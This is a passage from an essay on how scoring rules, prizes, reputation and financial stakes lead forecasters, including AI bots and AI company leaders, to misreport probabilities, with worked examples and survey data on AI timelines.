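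Prize cut-offs also give forecasters a reason to gamble. Someone on course for a $45 prize will get nothing under the $50 rule, so she has little to lose by making her remaining forecasts bolder. Metaculus' *Official Competition Rules for the Bridgewater Open Forecasting Tournament*, which governed a contest held in early 2026 with a $30,000 pool, limited prizes to the top 50 forecasters in each of two categories. An entrant in 55th place had much the same incentive to gamble as someone trailing in a contest with a single prize.

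### What Sempere and Lawsen found

*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) contains the most complete list of such faults on working platforms. Sempere and Lawsen were both active forecasters, and one of them was then in the top 50 on Metaculus.

Their most serious finding concerned Good Judgment Open, the public site where Good Judgment looks for new superforecasters. The site averaged a forecaster's daily Brier scores from the day a question opened until the day it resolved. If a question due to run for a year resolved after two weeks, those two weeks counted as much as a full year would have.

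Sempere and Lawsen take an event that has a 10% chance of happening after two weeks and otherwise will not happen at all, in which case the question resolves no at the end of the year. A forecaster reports *r* for the first two weeks and 0 from then on. Her expected loss is

0.1 × (1 − *r*)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × *r*²

because a mistaken high forecast costs her only two weeks out of 52, while a mistaken low one counts in full. The loss is smallest at *r* = 0.74, so someone who believes 10% should report 74%. The gap grows as the early period gets shorter. If an event has a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question and no chance afterwards, the best report for that day is about 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen give 99.86%, but they put 1 into their formula where they should have put 0.01.)

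Many questions about AI work this way. A company can release a model or announce a breakthrough on any day, but a question about whether it will do so by 2030 cannot resolve no until 2030. Under the Good Judgment Open score, early forecasts on such a question would be too high, so readers would think that forecasters expected rapid progress.

There is some evidence that forecasters responded to this incentive. On CSET-Foretell, a policy forecasting site with the same kind of score, a forecaster in the top 1% commented publicly on a question about whether the US government would sue Apple, Amazon or Facebook. He wrote that he would get a lot of points for a yes, and that the question probably wouldn't resolve as no for five years, when "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions". Sempere and Lawsen also show a Good Judgment Open question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave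 office, on which the consensus started suspiciously high. They doubt that forecasters did this on purpose, and a single question could have started high for other reasons.

Good Judgment told them that it already knew about the problem and had raised it with IARPA during the original tournament, but that other participants had voted against correcting it. It added that its private platform for superforecasters has a proper scoring rule. This eases the worry about the superforecasters' current forecasts more than the worry about how the company finds superforecasters, since the public site still ranked candidates by the faulty score.

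The fault may also affect the evidence for averaging forecasts and then moving the result away from 0.5. Some of that evidence comes from IARPA's tournament, and Sempere and Lawsen show that the faulty score can reward this adjustment even when the original probabilities are right. They guess that the effect is small.

Metaculus was already avoiding this mistake by 2021. When a question resolves early, Metaculus scores everyone zero for the days left until the scheduled close. The first two weeks of a one-year question then have the same weight whichever way it resolves, and the best report in the example above is 10% again. Forecasters who were right are often disappointed by their small scores, and new users complained so often that Metaculus added an explanation to its site.

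### Skipping questions and copying the crowd

Answering uncertain questions tends to worsen a good average Brier score, and Sempere and Lawsen show that some forecasts are certain to worsen it. If a forecaster's average is 0.09, any forecast between 0.3 and 0.7 will make it worse whether or not the event happens, because even the better outcome gives a score above 0.09.

Averaging relative scores also discourages useful answers. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and a good forecaster knows it will not happen. If she reports 0%, her score beats the crowd's by only 0.0025. In Sempere and Lawsen's experience, good forecasters beat the crowd by 0.05 or more per question, so this correct answer would lower her average.

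Adding scores up instead of averaging them removes the penalty for answering, but it rewards people who contribute no information. Suppose two forecasters report 0.2 and 0.8, and a third, who knows nothing about the subject, reports 0.5. Her Peer score is 22 whichever way the question resolves, because the forecaster who is wrong loses more than the one who is right gains. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, an analysis of Metaculus' spring 2026 tournament for AI bots, the site's own crowd forecast has an average Peer score of 14.8. It has ranked in the top ten of the main leaderboard over every two-year period since 2016, so a person who copied it on every question would look like one of the best forecasters in the world.

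Metaculus therefore hides the crowd forecast for an initial period on many tournament questions. It also replaced its old points system in late 2023. Sempere and Lawsen wrote that under the old system, forecasters generally lost points only if they were both wrong and confident, and that someone could probably have reached the top 100 within a few months by copying the median forecast.

Rank still depends heavily on how many questions an entrant answers. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus' own bots came 33rd out of 1,130 in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, and also 33rd among the 54 entrants who had answered more than three quarters of the questions. All 32 people ahead of it were in that group, and it beat more than a thousand others largely because they had answered fewer questions. Its "top 3%" finish is therefore a very misleading measure of its accuracy.

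### Keeping quiet

Dora's reason to stay silent about the filing applies wherever pay or rank depends on beating others. Sempere and Lawsen give an example from Forecasting AI Progress, a Metaculus tournament that began in December 2020 with $50,000 in prizes. Participation in the first round was so low that the organisers required each participant to post at least three comments in later rounds. One of the site's top ten forecasters told Sempere and Lawsen about commenting less over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, after realising that "it's better for me not to share".

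They also found that, of the ten highest-ranked forecasters on Metaculus, five had commented on 6% or fewer of the questions they had answered, though one had commented on 60%. This is weaker evidence than the admission, because forecasters may skip comments to save time and there is no comparison with a site that doesn't rank people. But it does suggest that the crowd forecast on Metaculus misses some of what its best members know.

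Forecasters can't withhold all their information. On Good Judgment Open, others could see each person's probabilities, so a 100% forecast from someone with a strong record was a hint even without a comment. Forecasters also benefit from posting their reasoning when it is bad, because others give them useful corrections.

The Metaculus Cup, held three times a year, offers a more direct remedy by splitting its $5,000 prize into one pool for forecasts and another for the best comments, according to *The Metaculus Cup Series Is Live*. A comment prize would pay Dora something for posting about the filing. Whether it would be enough to persuade her to post depends on how large her share of the forecasting pool would be if she kept quiet.

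Forecasters could also gain by misleading others. Sempere and Lawsen found no serious case of this on a forecasting site, so they turned to PredictIt, a political betting market. In 2017 an unknown outfit called Delphi Analytica published a poll in which the musician Kid Rock led Senator Debbie Stabenow. The price of a bet on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63, then recovered to 70. A political scientist who investigated thought the main motive was probably mischief, but anyone who knew the poll was fake could have profited.

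An easier way to cheat is to open extra accounts and forecast badly with them, which lowers the average that other accounts have to beat. This helps the cheat only on questions that few rivals have answered, because every rival who answered gains just as much. Metaculus bans multiple entries in its competitions and disqualifies anyone who makes them.

### Bots against professionals in 2026

Three times a year, Metaculus runs a tournament for AI forecasting bots with a $50,000 prize pool and 300 to 500 questions. It also picks ten professional forecasters, based on their past record, to answer a sample of the same questions. Metaculus combines the professionals into one team and the ten best bots into another. It selects the bots by their results on the questions the professionals did not answer, so that luck on the shared questions does not affect the selection.

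In summer 2026, the professionals led the bots by an average of 0.26 points per question (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two teams' probabilities for the correct answer, so a lead of 0.26 is equivalent to the professionals giving the correct answer 60% and the bots giving it about 59.8%. The two-sided *p*-value was 0.935, meaning two equally good teams would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time.

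That *p*-value implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way. Metaculus would need over 500 times as many questions to confirm a true lead of 0.26 points. One season can be enough to detect larger gaps, and the professionals' leads of 17.7 points in the first quarter of 2025 and 20 in the second were both statistically significant. In spring 2026 the professionals led by 1.25 points on 99 shared questions, with a 95% interval ranging from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the bots.

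Individual rankings are even less reliable. Professionals would have taken nine of the top ten places on a joint leaderboard in spring and six in summer, although the gap between the teams had moved by only one point. The top ten bots in spring averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 points per question, but each average had an interval about 8.5 points wide, so none was clearly better than the others. The winner scored 5,442 in total and the tenth-placed bot scored 3,749. The squared rule would pay the winner 2.1 times as much, although luck may explain much of the difference in their scores.

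The Metaculus Cup, which people and bots enter together, gives noisier results because it is shorter. Bots can't win money in it. The spring 2026 Cup had about fifty questions, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people came first and second and a bot from the forecasting company Preseen came third. On 20 August, partway through the summer Cup, a bot was in the lead and bots held five of the top ten places. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. The comparison is fair, and he makes it even though the results make his own side look good.

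### Whether bot builders have the same incentives

A bot's builder may want a prize, and can have the program push every probability towards 0 or 1 before submitting it. The squared rule rewards this in the same circumstances as it does for Dora, but the reward should be very small with nearly 300 scored questions on subjects from elections to petrol prices. Builders also have less chance to react to one another. In the spring tournament, each question was open to bots for only an hour and a half, and Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from them.

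Some builders did find another way to raise their scores. On questions with a numerical answer, a forecaster submits a curve showing how likely each value is, and the score depends on the curve's height at the true value. On a question about how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, some bots put all their probability on whole numbers, in a row of tall spikes that Metaculus calls a "porcupine distribution". This was honest in one sense, because deliveries are always whole numbers. But the extra points did not reflect skill at forecasting deliveries, and human forecasters, who set their curves by clicking on a screen, could not easily copy the trick. Metaculus now converts such questions to a format that scores whole numbers directly.

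The rules also make it hard for builders to keep their methods secret. According to Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*, every bot must post its reasoning with each forecast, and builders must be willing to share their code or describe how the bot works. To collect a prize, they must also fill in a survey about their methods, according to *Announcing Metaculus Summer 2026 FutureEval Bot Tournament*. Human entrants in ordinary tournaments don't have to disclose their methods.

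The same 2026 rules allow one prize-eligible bot per user. Without this limit, a builder whose bot earns 5% of the pool could enter an exact copy and collect about 9.5%. On linked questions, she could do better by entering one bot that assumes fast AI progress and another that assumes slow progress. The losing bot's negative total would not reduce her winnings, while the winning bot's total would be large and then squared. In 2024, Metaculus applied the limit to teams as well as individuals, which prevents a team from entering one bot per colleague.

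The limit applies only to prizes, so a company can enter more than one bot. Two bots with Preseen's name, Preseen-Atlas and Preseen-Chestnut, finished second and fifth in spring 2026. Their average scores were almost identical, at just under 18.3 points, and Chestnut ranked lower because it had answered fewer questions. A company that enters two bots can win money with only one, but it has two chances at a high ranking to show its customers.

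## Reputation and other stakes outside the contest

A forecasting company may value the customers it wins through a high ranking far more than its share of a $50,000 prize pool, and Metaculus does not control that reward. Many forecasters have stakes outside the contest. Some want a reputation for skill, others want to change what investors, voters or regulators believe, and a few will profit from the event itself or already know its outcome. An organiser who pays by a proper scoring rule has to compete with these stakes, which are often larger than anything she can offer.

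### Sharing the blame

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) explains why managers who worry about their reputations may copy one another and ignore what they privately know. The managers in the model choose investments, but the argument also applies to experts who give their forecasts in public, one after another.

Suppose Ella and Farid each have to say whether AI will pass a certain test this year, and everyone initially thinks yes and no are equally likely. Half of all experts are skilled, and a skilled expert's private evidence is right 90% of the time. An unskilled expert's evidence is no better than a coin toss. Nobody, including the experts, knows who is skilled. The crucial assumption is that skilled experts all have the same evidence, while unskilled experts see unrelated noise.

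Ella goes first and says yes. Farid's evidence points to no. If the audience takes both answers at face value, this is how likely it will think he is to be skilled once the year is over:

| Farid's answer | If he turns out right | If he turns out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, like Ella | 66% | 33% |
| No, unlike Ella | 60% | 7% |

Disagreeing with Ella hurts Farid's reputation even when he is right, because two skilled experts would never disagree. It hurts far more when he is wrong. If they are both wrong, the audience will think they may both be skilled but unlucky. Moreno de Barreda calls this "share the blame" in her lecture slides *Reputational Herding* (2011). Ella's evidence and Farid's cancel out, so he thinks each outcome equally likely. His reputation will average 33% if he honestly says no and 50% if he says yes, so he says yes. Anyone who then counts two experts in favour is counting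 Ella's evidence twice.

Scharfstein and Stein believed that herding required this link between skilled people's errors. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) replied, in a comment also called *Herd Behavior and Investment*, that herding requires it only in a special case, which in the example is when opinion starts at exactly 50%. Suppose instead that everyone starts at 60% and that the experts' evidence is independent. Ella's yes raises the probability to 78%, and Farid's contrary evidence brings it back to 60%.

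If an organiser now asks Farid for a probability, his honest answer of 60% will reveal that his evidence pointed to no and that he thinks this evidence is more likely wrong than right. Reporting 89%, which is what he would believe if his evidence had agreed with Ella's, raises his expected reputation from 36% to 45%. It also puts his report 29 points above his belief, though he has no wish to mislead anyone about AI.

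An organiser can largely prevent this kind of herding by collecting everyone's answers before showing any of them. This is harder in a panel that repeats its questions. Murphy and colleagues plan to repeat LEAP's earlier questions starting in its second year, by which time the panellists will have been able to compare their forecasts with other people's.

### Towards the consensus or away from it

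Forecasters can be drawn toward the consensus without hearing one another, as long as they know what most people think. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) sets out two theories of how they respond, one in which forecasters want an audience to believe they are well informed and another in which they want to win a contest.

Take Greta, who has to say how many months it will be until an AI system can do a certain job. The public consensus is 36 months. Her private evidence points to 12, and she considers the two equally reliable, so she believes 24. In general, if *τ* is the precision of the private evidence (one divided by its variance) and *ν* is the precision of the consensus, an honest forecaster gives her private evidence a weight of

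*w* = *τ*/(*τ* + *ν*)

and gives the rest to the consensus. Greta's weight is one half.

Now suppose that Greta wants to look well informed, and that her audience assumes she is honest. If she reports 24 months, the audience will conclude that her private evidence pointed to 12, and will compare that 12 with the outcome when the job is finished. Since she expects the outcome to be around 24, she expects her evidence to look a year off. If she reports 30 months, the audience will conclude that her evidence pointed to 24, which matches the outcome she expects. She therefore reports 30, applying the weight twice and giving her evidence a weight of *w*², or a quarter.

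In a contest with very many entrants and one prize for the closest forecast, she has to consider how many people she would share the prize with. Most of her rivals are near the consensus. If she moves a little further from it than 24, she hardly reduces her chance of being right, because her belief is almost flat around its peak, but she will share the prize with fewer people. Everyone else can reason this way too. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that, in equilibrium, each forecaster gives her own evidence a weight of

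(√(*τ*² + 4*ντ*) − *τ*)/2*ν*

which is always more than the honest weight. For Greta it is 0.62.

| What Greta wants | Weight on her own evidence | Her report |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate forecast | 0.50 | 24 months |
| To look well informed to a trusting audience | 0.25 | 30 months |
| To win a large contest | 0.62 | 21 months |

The 30-month report depends on the audience being naive. An audience that understands Greta's motive will correct for it, which gives her reason to shade further. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that no equilibrium lets the audience recover her evidence exactly. A much cruder message can survive, such as "sooner than most people think" or "later than most people think". If the consensus and her evidence each have a typical error of 12 months, the audience will read "sooner" as about 29 months and "later" as about 43. Forecasters whose evidence points to 12 months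 and to 35 months will both say "sooner". Neither message is biased, but the audience never learns most of what the forecasters know.

This problem disappears if the audience commits beforehand to judging Greta by the size of her error, because she then does best to report 24. It also disappears if there is no consensus. If she knows how skilled she is, though, she has a reason to exaggerate, since better-informed people stray further from the consensus on average. The theory can therefore explain both timid and bold forecasts, depending on what forecasters know about their own skill, so it is hard to refute from forecasts alone. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested it in a laboratory. As predicted, people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain, but some of their other behaviour did not fit the theory.

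### What economic forecasters do

Economists have studied these motives in their own profession for decades, with far more data than anyone has on AI forecasters. In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Laster, Bennett and Geoum examined 1,197 forecasts of US economic growth that 129 firms gave to the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* between 1976 and 1995. They began by observing that employers want both accuracy and publicity from a forecaster. The newsletter held an annual dinner for its most accurate forecaster, and *Business Week* printed a profile and photograph of the winner of its own survey. Reporters had little reason to name the worst forecasters.

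Of 38 firms with long records, only one beat the consensus forecast over the whole period, and none of the four that beat it in the first half did so again in the second. Firms that wanted only accuracy should therefore have stayed close to the consensus. Banks and industrial companies, which Laster and colleagues expected to care most about accuracy, stayed relatively close. Independent forecasters, who had the most to gain from publicity, strayed furthest.

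Lamont's *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* reached a similar conclusion from *Business Week*'s forecasts. As forecasters became older and more established, their forecasts became more radical and less accurate. According to The University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996), his data covered 118 economists, whose growth forecasts moved another 0.22 percentage points from the consensus for every ten years of experience, a large shift when growth is often only 2 or 3%. Most of the increase came from 11 people who founded consulting firms under their own names, while those who stayed with one employer changed little.

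If publicity is the cause, forecasters should behave differently when they are anonymous. Stark (1997), in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, repeated Lamont's test on a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia survey that does not reveal who gave which forecast, and his results contradicted Lamont's. This suggests that forecasters exaggerate when they have an audience, but Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies*, found that forecasts were even more spread out in the anonymous survey than in *Business Week*'s. They also report that, according to people in the industry, forecasters often send the anonymous survey the numbers they have already prepared for publication, in which case anonymity would do little to make the forecasts more honest.

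Marinovic and colleagues also estimated how much weight *Business Week*'s forecasters gave to their private information between 1972 and 2004. The weight was about 0.27, twice the 0.13 that honest forecasters would have given it. They concluded that the wish to stand out was much stronger than the wish to seem sound. Their method assumes that all forecasters start from the same view of the economy, and they acknowledge that the estimate will be too high if forecasters start from different views. Overconfident forecasters, who honestly overrate their own information, would produce the same pattern. In *Forecaster Misbehavior*, Broer and Kohlhas consider both overconfidence and the wish to stand out as explanations for the Philadelphia survey, where forecasters overreact to public information as well as to their own.

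Some evidence suggests the opposite tendency among stock analysts. Marinovic and colleagues cite studies in which less experienced analysts stay closer to the consensus, presumably because they have yet to establish a reputation and could lose their jobs. For AI, this would suggest looking for exaggeration among people whose living depends on their public profile, such as consultants and commentators, and for caution among junior researchers who answer under their own names.

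### Do company leaders shorten their timelines?

A forecaster who exaggerates to stand out may do so in either direction. People who want to change an audience's beliefs have a preferred direction, and critics of AI companies often accuse the companies' leaders of exactly this. The argument goes as follows:

1. Company leaders predict powerful AI sooner than other well-informed people do.
2. Earlier dates help them to raise money.
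3. They would give later dates if they had no money to raise.

Murphy and colleagues contrast AI company leaders' predictions of human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029 with the views of LEAP's experts, most of whom expected it later. In January 2025, for instance, Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted systems broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. The leaders' predictions have no agreed resolution rules, so we can't measure exactly how far they are from a LEAP forecast, but they are clearly earlier.

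The second premise is plausible, and there is a close parallel in finance. Marinovic and colleagues review studies finding that stock analysts tend to be too optimistic, partly because their employers want investment-banking business from the companies the analysts cover. Analysts with a history of optimism have had better careers than equally accurate colleagues. In Marinovic and colleagues' model of such forecasters, those with better information tilt their forecasts more. An AI company leader who has seen unreleased systems has better information in this sense.

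Predicting an early date may not always benefit a leader. Investors can hold the prediction against the leader when the date passes, and talk of superhuman machines may attract regulators as well as money. Investors can also adjust for exaggeration. Suppose a leader believes that artificial general intelligence will arrive in 2036 but says 2031. If investors know that leaders generally subtract five years, they will add the five years back. But they will then take a leader who honestly says 2036 to mean 2041. Because leaders must then exaggerate to be understood, the habit can persist even when it deceives no one.

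The argument depends most on its third premise, which has the least evidence behind it. People who expect AI to transform the world soon are more likely to start AI companies, so leaders would give early dates even if all of them were honest. They may also have better information, or they may have come to believe their companies' story, in which case their stake has distorted their belief but they report it honestly. Todd's finding that company leaders were only a little too optimistic does not settle whether they exaggerated, since a leader whose real belief was too cautious could exaggerate and end up nearly right.

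A comparison between leaders gives the argument modest support. In August 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, put AGI perhaps five to ten years away. That is later than predicted by Amodei or by OpenAI's Sam Altman, who in January 2025 expected AGI during the US presidential term that ends in January 2029. DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, can fund its research from other businesses, while Anthropic and OpenAI have had to raise money from outside. But the three men mean somewhat different things by their predictions, and a pattern among three people could easily be chance. Better evidence would be a leader's private forecasts, or a record of whether public dates move earlier just before funding rounds.

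### The mirror argument

Defenders of the companies can turn the same argument on their opponents. A critic who has built a career on calling AI overhyped has readers who want to hear it again, and revising his forecast would embarrass him. A safety campaigner depends on donors and politicians who act only when danger seems close, so she has reason to give shorter timelines, as company leaders allegedly do, and higher estimates of the risk.

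The objections are similar. People who find AI overhyped become critics, and people who fear it become campaigners, so their forecasts would differ from other people's even without an incentive. Campaigners also lose credibility when a deadline passes without disaster. They usually have much less money at stake than AI company founders, though reputation can matter as much as money.

An audience can find a motive for almost any forecast about AI, so it learns little from finding one. A forecast is stronger evidence of belief when people who believe it are much more likely to make it than people who don't. Suppose a leader who believes that AGI is near says so 95% of the time, and one who doesn't believe it says so 60% of the time. An investor who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the leader believes it should raise that to only 61% if he says AGI is near, but lower it to 11%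 if he says AGI is far off. A forecast that goes against the speaker's interest is much better evidence of what he believes. This also applies to a campaigner who announces that the danger is further away than she thought.

A forecaster's motive also doesn't show whether the forecast is true. If a leader would say AGI is coming "soon" whatever he believed, his saying so is not evidence that it is near or far off.

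### Whether experts' forecasts follow their employers

Larger groups make it easier to test whether people's jobs influence their forecasts. Laster and colleagues looked for a tilt towards the employer's interest and found none. In five of their six categories of employer, the average forecast of economic growth was within a tenth of a percentage point of the consensus. They warn that nearly every firm benefits from growth, so their categories may not have separated those who wanted high numbers from those who wanted low ones. Ito had earlier studied exchange rates, where importers and exporters have opposite interests, and did find that forecasts leaned towards outcomes that would help the forecaster's employer.

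LEAP offers a similar test for AI. Its panel has four groups of experts: computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry, and people in policy and think tanks. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each group with every other on questions where a higher or lower answer clearly implied faster AI progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a difference significant at the 5% level, while chance alone would produce about 20. The excess could reflect a few real differences, but because the same people answered all the questions, one unusual set of respondents could also produce many significant results. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the groups.

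This is fairly good evidence against the common assumption that people who work in the AI industry forecast much faster progress than academics do. It is weaker evidence about staff at the leading companies, because only 20 of the panel's 76 industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If those 20 had added 20 percentage points to every forecast, the industry average would have risen by only about five points. With groups of this size and a typical spread of 25 points between individual answers, two averages have to differ by about eight points for the gap to be statistically significant. The test could therefore have missed a large exaggeration by the people with the most at stake.

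Comparing groups also cannot detect a distortion they all share. If economists and engineers both hold back their most extreme forecasts to avoid looking foolish, their answers will agree.

LEAP can show very little about the leaders' motives. An engineer who answers its survey is not addressing investors and is rewarded for accuracy, so her incentives differ from her chief executive's. The results are some evidence against the claim that the leaders' early dates come from inside knowledge, since staff would share some of that knowledge and industry forecasts would probably predict noticeably faster progress. But the forecasts of the 20 staff are again hard to detect in the results, and Murphy and colleagues also warn that respondents to any survey may express their preferences instead of their beliefs.

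### Profiting from the event

A stake in the event does not always distort a forecast. Suppose an engineer owns shares that will rise if her company releases a model by June. Her forecast doesn't affect the release, so if she cares only about her average payment, the shares don't change her best report.

The shares do make a difference if she dislikes risk. Suppose she thinks the release has a 50% chance, the organiser pays her $100 × (1 − Brier score), and the shares will bring her $200 if it happens. Reporting a lower probability earns her more if the release doesn't happen, so the forecast works as insurance. If these were her only sources of money, and her satisfaction grew with the square root of the total, she would do best to report about 37%. If she also had ordinary savings, the effect would be negligible for a small survey payment. It could matter more in a prediction market, where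 people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. An illustrator who fears for his job, for example, might knowingly pay too much there for a bet on rapid AI progress.

Some LEAP panellists have skipped questions because they had inside information. This is proper, and the remaining answers can all be honest, but the panel loses its best-informed members on the questions they know most about. Suppose 10 of 100 panellists know that a model will come out by June, and the other 90 each give it a 40% chance. The average forecast is 40% if the insiders skip the question and 46% if they answer. The median is 40% either way, so an organiser who publishes medians loses almost nothing in this case.

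Insiders have a strong reason to trade in prediction markets. If a contract that pays $1 costs 30 cents, and an employee knows that the event will happen, she can buy 10,000 contracts and make $7,000. In December 2025 an account on the prediction market Polymarket reportedly made about $1 million on questions about Google's annual list of top searches, after earlier profiting from bets on the release date of a Gemini model. The pattern suggests inside knowledge, though a trading record alone cannot prove it. In February 2026 *Wired* reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets.

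Insider trading can make a market's forecast more accurate, because the insider's purchases push the price towards the truth, but the people who sold the insider the contracts lose money. If traders come to suspect that they are always trading against company employees, they will stop trading, and the market will have no useful price on questions where no insider is active. A worse danger is that an employee with some control over a release could bet that it will be late and then delay it, so that the market changes the event it was supposed to forecast.

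### Bets that nobody can collect

Some forecasters who expect an AI catastrophe have no way to profit from being right. A contract that pays $1 if AI wipes out humanity by 2040 is worth nothing even to someone who is sure it will happen, because no buyer could ever collect. Its price will therefore be close to zero whatever traders believe.

Proper scoring rules fail for the same reason. Suppose the organiser pays out in 2040 and Hugo believes the chance of extinction by then is 10%. He can spend his payment only if humanity survives, and in that case his Brier loss is *r*², where *r* is his report. His best report is 0, and it would still be 0 if he believed the chance was 1% or 90%.

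In less extreme catastrophes money would still have some value. If a dollar is worth only a fraction *v* of its normal value after the event, a forecaster who believes *p* minimises

*pv*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*²

and her best report is

*r* = *pv*/(*pv* + 1 − *p*)

If she believes the probability is 10%, she should report 5.3% when money would keep half its value afterwards, and 1.1% when it would keep a tenth. The same formula applies to very good outcomes. Someone who expects advanced AI to make everyone so rich that an extra $100 hardly matters also has a reason to understate how likely advanced AI is.

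Two people can get around this by having the sceptic pay first. Suppose Irene, the sceptic, gives Hugo $100 now, and he promises to pay her $200 in ten years if humanity is still here. The economist Bryan Caplan and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made such a bet in 2017. If Hugo can invest the $100 at 5% a year, it will grow to $163, so he expects to gain if he thinks humanity's chance of survival is below 163/200, or about 81%. Accepting the bet therefore seems to show that he puts the risk above about 19%.

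But the bet is also a loan at 7.2% a year. Hugo might accept because he needs the money, or refuse despite his fears because he has no use for it. Irene has to trust that he will be able to pay in ten years, even though he doesn't expect to need savings. Such a bet can show that a person takes his own forecast seriously, but it gives only a rough idea of his probability.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

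Ottaviani and Sørensen's main model, like the usual proof that proper scoring rules reward honesty, assumes that a forecast cannot affect what it predicts, but forecasts about AI sometimes can. Investors who believe a prediction of rapid progress may pay for the chips that make progress rapid, and regulators who believe a warning may prevent the accident it predicts.

Suppose a serious AI accident has a 20% chance of happening by 2030 if nobody publishes a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast leads companies to take precautions that cut that chance by half a point. If a respected panel publishes 20%, the risk falls to 10%, and the panel looks alarmist. If it publishes 10%, the risk falls only to 15%, and the panel looks complacent. Only a forecast of about 13.3% matches the risk that remains after companies respond to it.

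Even so, the panel would get a better expected Brier score by exaggerating the risk. If it published 22.5% instead of 13.3%, the risk would fall to 8.75%. Its forecast would then be much too high, but accidents would be rarer and so easier to predict, and its expected loss would fall from 0.116 to 0.099.

A panel that cared more about preventing accidents than about its score would go further and publish 40%, which on these assumptions would remove the risk. Anyone who later checked its record would find a confident warning about an accident that never happened, and could easily mistake it for a campaigner's exaggeration even though it had worked.

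A single member of a large panel has almost no influence on the published figure, so she has little reason to misreport in order to change it. She still needs to know which question the organiser is asking. "How likely is an accident?" may mean how likely it is if nobody acts on the forecasts, or how likely it is once everyone has read them. In the example, the honest answers are 20% and 13.3% respectively, and an organiser who doesn't specify which she wants will end up averaging answers to both questions.

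## Expert surveys: who answers, how carefully and for what pay

Answers to surveys about AI can be a poor guide to what experts think, even though most respondents have no prize to win or investors to impress. An organiser who pays nothing for accuracy gives them little reason to think hard, read the question closely or answer at all.

### Honest answers that mislead

Suppose Jonas, a machine-learning researcher, takes a survey that pays a flat $50. One question is how likely AI is to pass a certain test within five years. His first guess is 50%, and he knows that an hour's reading would move him to either 20% or 80%. Under the Brier score, the hour would cut his expected loss from 0.25 to 0.16. The fee is the same either way, so he reports 50%. That is his honest belief at the time, but it is much less informative to the organiser than the answer he could have given after reading.

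Changing this by paying him for accuracy would be expensive. If the organiser offers $100 × (1 − Brier score), the hour's reading earns him $9 more on average. If he values his time at $200 an hour, she would have to offer about $2,200 × (1 − Brier score) on this one question to make the reading worthwhile.

Respondents who have never thought about a question may also take their answers from its wording. Others answer expressively, using a forecast to show how they feel. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that some researchers in its 2023 survey wrote "never" or "infinity" when asked how many years a milestone would take. Some probably meant it, while others may have been showing impatience with the question. Expressive respondents aren't trying to win anything or change anyone's mind, so even a small reward for accuracy might make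 them stop answering this way.

Finally, people who care about a subject are more likely to answer questions about it. An organiser needs a different check for each of these problems, and a different one again for deliberate misreporting:

| Problem | Does the respondent report a real belief? | How an organiser can look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort | Yes, but a hasty one | Time taken, contradictory answers |
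| Answers that follow the wording | Yes, but the question helped to form it | Give random groups different wordings |
| Expressive answers | Often not | Pay a random group for accuracy |
| Skewed sample | Yes | Compare people who answered with people who declined |
| Deliberate misreporting | No | Compare public answers with private ones |

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The first two surveys went to authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. The 2023 survey went to authors at six venues. It reached 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses, up from 738 in 2022. The response rate was 15%, somewhat lower than in 2016. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in the group's *FAQ* on their methods that the 2024 results were "coming soon".

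Grace and her colleagues tested the effect of payment in 2023 by offering $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, to a random 5% of the people on their list and nothing to another 5%. Many more people answered in the paid group, so the researchers extended the offer to everyone. The payment did not depend on people's answers. In the introduction to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts told respondents to expect about 15 minutes of questions and asked only for their "current best guesses".

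Some of the 2023 answers show signs of haste. On at least one question each, 196 respondents (7%) gave probabilities that fell over time, which is inconsistent because an event that has happened by 2033 has also happened by 2043. Others typed a calendar year where the question asked for a number of years. Grace and colleagues removed the first kind of answer and corrected the second.

They asked about two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" arrives when machines can do the same for every occupation. In both cases the question was when this would become feasible, whether or not anybody adopted it. The combined forecasts were:

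| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| High-level machine intelligence, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labor, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Full automation of labor, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

These dates show what researchers thought when surveyed, and the latest were collected three years ago. Other forecasts have changed a lot since then. The median Metaculus date for AGI moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, according to the 2025 journal version of the paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

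### Dates that depend on the wording

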